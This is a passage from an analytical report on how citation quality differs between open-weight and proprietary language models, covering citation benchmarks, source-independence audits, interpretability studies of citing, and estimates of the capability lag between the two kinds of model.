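Software that only checks finished citations may achieve less, because deleting a bad citation does not supply a good one. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), Michaels and Johnson had the open-weight Gemma 4 31B answer 47 scientific questions, each with ten papers as possible sources. They then added one program that removed irrelevant passages before the model answered and another that deleted unsupported citations afterwards. The share of claims supported by the cited papers rose from 0.741 to 0.758, but the gain was not statistically significant.

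The case for adding citations later also depends on citing while answering making the answers worse, but training can prevent that. The two LongCite models scored 71.7 and 70.4 for correctness while citing, compared with 67.6 and 65.6 for versions trained on the same answers without citations, which didn't have to cite. Zhang and colleagues compared responses from the two 9B models by hand and found that the one trained without citations relied more on the beginning of the context.

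### When scoring citations changes the ranking

One reason to score citations as well as answers is that citations can save readers time. The reports in GovReport average 8,734 words, so a reader without citations may have to search a whole report to check one figure. LongCite-9B's citations on the same task were only a few sentences long.

CiteVQA, which asks models to mark their evidence on the page, gives a clear example in which two models swap ranks. The relevance score in the table rates how well the marked evidence supports the answer.

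| Model | Access | Answer | Relevance | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open-weight | 76.5 | 24.6 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Proprietary | 71.5 | 56.6 | 33.7 |

Seven open-weight models had higher answer scores than GPT-5.2, but all seven had lower joint scores. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, scored 5 points higher than GPT-5.2 on answers but more than 15 points lower on the joint score.

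The answer and joint scores use different scales, so subtracting one from the other is misleading. For the answer score, Ma and colleagues average the judge's grades and rescale the result to 100. The joint score counts only passes, which require a grade of at least 4 out of 5.

Suppose one model gets a 4 on all ten questions in a test, while another gets a 5 on five of them and a 3 on the rest. Both have an answer score of 80, but all of the first model's answers pass, compared with half of the second's.

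If the judge gave whole-number grades, Qwen3.5-397B's answer score means that between 41% and 96% of its answers got at least a 4. Its joint score was 18.3, so it gave a good answer without adequate evidence on at least 22% of the questions, and possibly on many more.

By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 might have had more passing answers than Qwen3.5-397B despite its lower average. The relevance score is a better check because it uses the same scale as the answer score, and GPT-5.2 leads on it by 32 points. Part of that lead may come from GPT-5.2 receiving sharper page images than most of the open-weight models did. On questions with one relevant document among several, GPT-5.2 was also slightly ahead on answers (72.4 to 71.9), so the ranking did not reverse.

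Leaving out citations does not always favour open-weight models. Michaels and Johnson compared their Gemma system, without the two added programs, with two proprietary models:

| System | Answer relevance | Claims supported by cited papers | Cited papers that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B with retrieval | 0.531 | 0.741 | 0.766 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.756 | 0.417 | 0.904 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking | 0.646 | 0.528 | 1.000 |

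The proprietary models gave more relevant answers and were better at choosing papers, but the papers they cited supported fewer of their claims. The comparison is between systems, not just models, because Gemma saw only retrieved passages, while the proprietary models read the full text of ten papers and combined what they found. Michaels and Johnson also relied on one judge model for the support scores.

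The researchers conclude that the proprietary models answered mostly from memory. The judge found no support in any of the ten papers for about 44% of these models' claims, so some of those claims plausibly came from memory. But the papers are long, and the judge may also have missed support in them.

### Right answers with weak sources

An answer with several supporting citations can still have weak evidence, because many web pages repeat the same original report. Zhao and colleagues looked for this problem in 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao that had passed the service's own answer check. They put each answer through a series of further checks and stopped at the first one it failed.

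| Result | Answers |
|---|---|
| No valid citation for a core claim | 23 |
| No second source | 4 |
| Sources not independent | 85 |
| Conflict between sources not acknowledged | 32 |
| Failed a later check | 27 |
| Passed every check | 85 |

The first three rows add up to 112 answers, or 44%. Most of these would score well on citation recall and precision. If three websites reprint one press release, all three support the claim, but together they are no stronger evidence than the press release alone.

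How serious this is depends on the question. One official source is enough for a train timetable, but a disputed death toll needs more. If only answers without a valid citation count as failures, the failure rate is 9%. The audit covers a single service and does not compare open-weight models with proprietary ones, but it does show that checking the answers is a poor substitute for checking the sources.

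Developers face the same problem in training. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model gets full credit for a correct date even if its sources are copies of each other. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a small model to grade an answer's use of sources from 1, for failing the first check, to 7, for passing every check.

They trained Qwen3-8B to answer from a fixed set of search results, using these grades as the only reward. A separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded Qwen's answers to 512 questions. The average grade rose from 2.83 before training to 4.19 after.

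The share of answers with a valid citation for a core claim rose from 64% to 96%, while the average grade among those answers rose only from 3.88 to 4.32. Roughly two-thirds of the overall gain therefore came from adding valid citations, and the rest from using sources better. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was right, so a ranking by accuracy could fail to show any of this improvement.

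### Whether a citation shows what the model used

A reader checking a statement needs only a passage that supports it. Researchers also need to know whether the model used that passage if they treat citations as evidence of where an answer came from, as Tang and colleagues do when they conclude that open-weight models answer from memory. Three studies have looked inside open-weight models for a link between citing a passage and using it, and their results differ.

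Tang and colleagues examined Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B on two sets of multi-document questions. When a model wrote a citation, they checked whether the positions receiving the most attention were in the correct chunk. They compared the number of correct citations with the number of correct chunks found this way. The correlations were all above 0.7, and Tang and colleagues conclude that citations can help verify whether a model is answering from the context.

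That conclusion goes too far, because they measured attention while the model was writing the citation, not the answer. A model that answered from memory and then looked for a matching passage would also attend to that passage when citing it. Another reason for caution is that Buchmann and Gurevych found that Llama models often attend to documents they don't cite.

Yan and colleagues tested more directly whether the model used the material it cited. They kept the model's response fixed, replaced the cited parts of the input with blank content of the same length, and measured how much less probable the response became. They then subtracted the effect of blanking out the same number of randomly chosen parts.

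Hiding the parts that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B cited had more effect than hiding random ones, so its citations gave some information about which parts it used. But in audio, hiding the parts that OmniTrace picked had 3.1 times as much effect as hiding the cited parts, and in documents it had 1.7 times as much. In video, the effects were about equal.

The other models gave mixed results. In audio, OmniTrace's choices also mattered more than the citations of MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B. In video and documents, however, MiniCPM-o 4.5's citations mattered more than OmniTrace's choices. How well a citation reflects what a model used therefore depends on the model and the kind of input.

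van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B decides whether to cite. They asked it simple factual questions, each time with either a short document that contained the answer or an irrelevant one. For a question about the capital of Uganda, the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." They copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other. They then measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation than to end the sentence.

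A match between names was important. Copying the internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or disrupt the citation, even though the question was worded the same way in both runs. The state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that a shortcut running alongside the writing of the answer may determine whether the model cites.

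Their experiment may exaggerate the role of names. The irrelevant documents had the same structure as the relevant ones and differed mainly in the names, so the model had few other clues. The study also covers only one model and identifies the parts involved without tracing the connections between them.

Another of their results supports the idea that citing and answering are partly separate. Amplifying the parts of the model that promote citation restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers. The same change did little for harder questions that need several documents, where the share of responses citing exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%.

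Outsiders usually can't run tests like these on proprietary models, so there is no good evidence on which kind of model, open-weight or proprietary, gives citations that more closely match the sources it used.

### Estimates of how far open-weight models lag

Analysts often express the gap between open-weight and proprietary models in months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated from Artificial Analysis benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best publicly available proprietary models.

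The usual way to measure an open-weight model's lag is to find when a proprietary model first reached the same score. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* applied this method to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, for a lag of 3.4 months. The longest lag in that analysis was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3.

Other estimates vary with what they measure. Epoch AI, a research group, reports an average lag of 4 months since January 2026 on its capabilities index. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, estimated that the release of Kimi K3 had cut the gap from 6–9 months to 3–5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 on private ones. Adding citation tests could also change the estimate, since the choice between public and private tests can double it.

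The Artificial Analysis index hardly covers citation. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general abilities. None of them has a separate score for whether cited passages support a model's statements.

AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the index, comes closest. Models work through thousands of business files and produce reports or other documents. Judge models then grade these documents, partly against a list of requirements. The judges are instructed to consider whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", but they don't receive the source files, so a well-formed citation to the wrong page could pass.

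Two other tests are somewhat relevant to the use of evidence. GDP.pdf, which makes up 5% of the index, has questions about long documents and grades the answers against task-specific criteria, some of which might require a source. AA-Omniscience, which makes up 15%, has factual questions and lowers the score for made-up answers, but the model has no documents to cite. The rest of the index covers coding, science, academic questions and the automation of office software.

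A total can also hide large differences between the skills the index does cover. Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. A lag calculated from the total averages over these differences, so a model's lag in citation could be shorter or longer.

On the citation benchmarks, the gap between open-weight and proprietary models seems to depend on the task. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5 when both had to cite sentences from news articles. On CiteVQA, however, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, released in 2026, had a joint score of 20.2, compared with 47.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already in use in April 2025. Gemma therefore lagged by at least eight months at marking evidence on a page. Neither benchmark included Kimi K3.1 Pro, so its citations can't be used to check Raschka's figure of three months.

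### Which conclusions accuracy supports

Accuracy is enough to show that one model answers a certain kind of question correctly more often than another, if the test is large enough. It is also a reasonable basis for choosing a model when users can check the result without a citation, for example by running a set of tests on a program.

Accuracy also reflects some of a model's ability to find evidence. When Ma and colleagues gave four open-weight models only the relevant document instead of several, their answer scores rose by 5 to 13 points, so a model that searches badly often gets lower answer scores. Zhang and colleagues found that LongCite-9B's more correct responses usually had better citations. But this link within one model's responses does not mean that the more accurate of two models also cites better, as the comparison of GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B shows.

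Accuracy alone doesn't show whether readers can check a model's answers, which requires measures such as citation recall and precision. It also doesn't show whether the model took its answers from the documents, which requires removing the documents or hiding parts of them. A three-month lag in accuracy is not evidence of a three-month lag in citing. If a developer plans to add citations with software, the relevant test covers the complete system, including the delay and the quality of the added citations.
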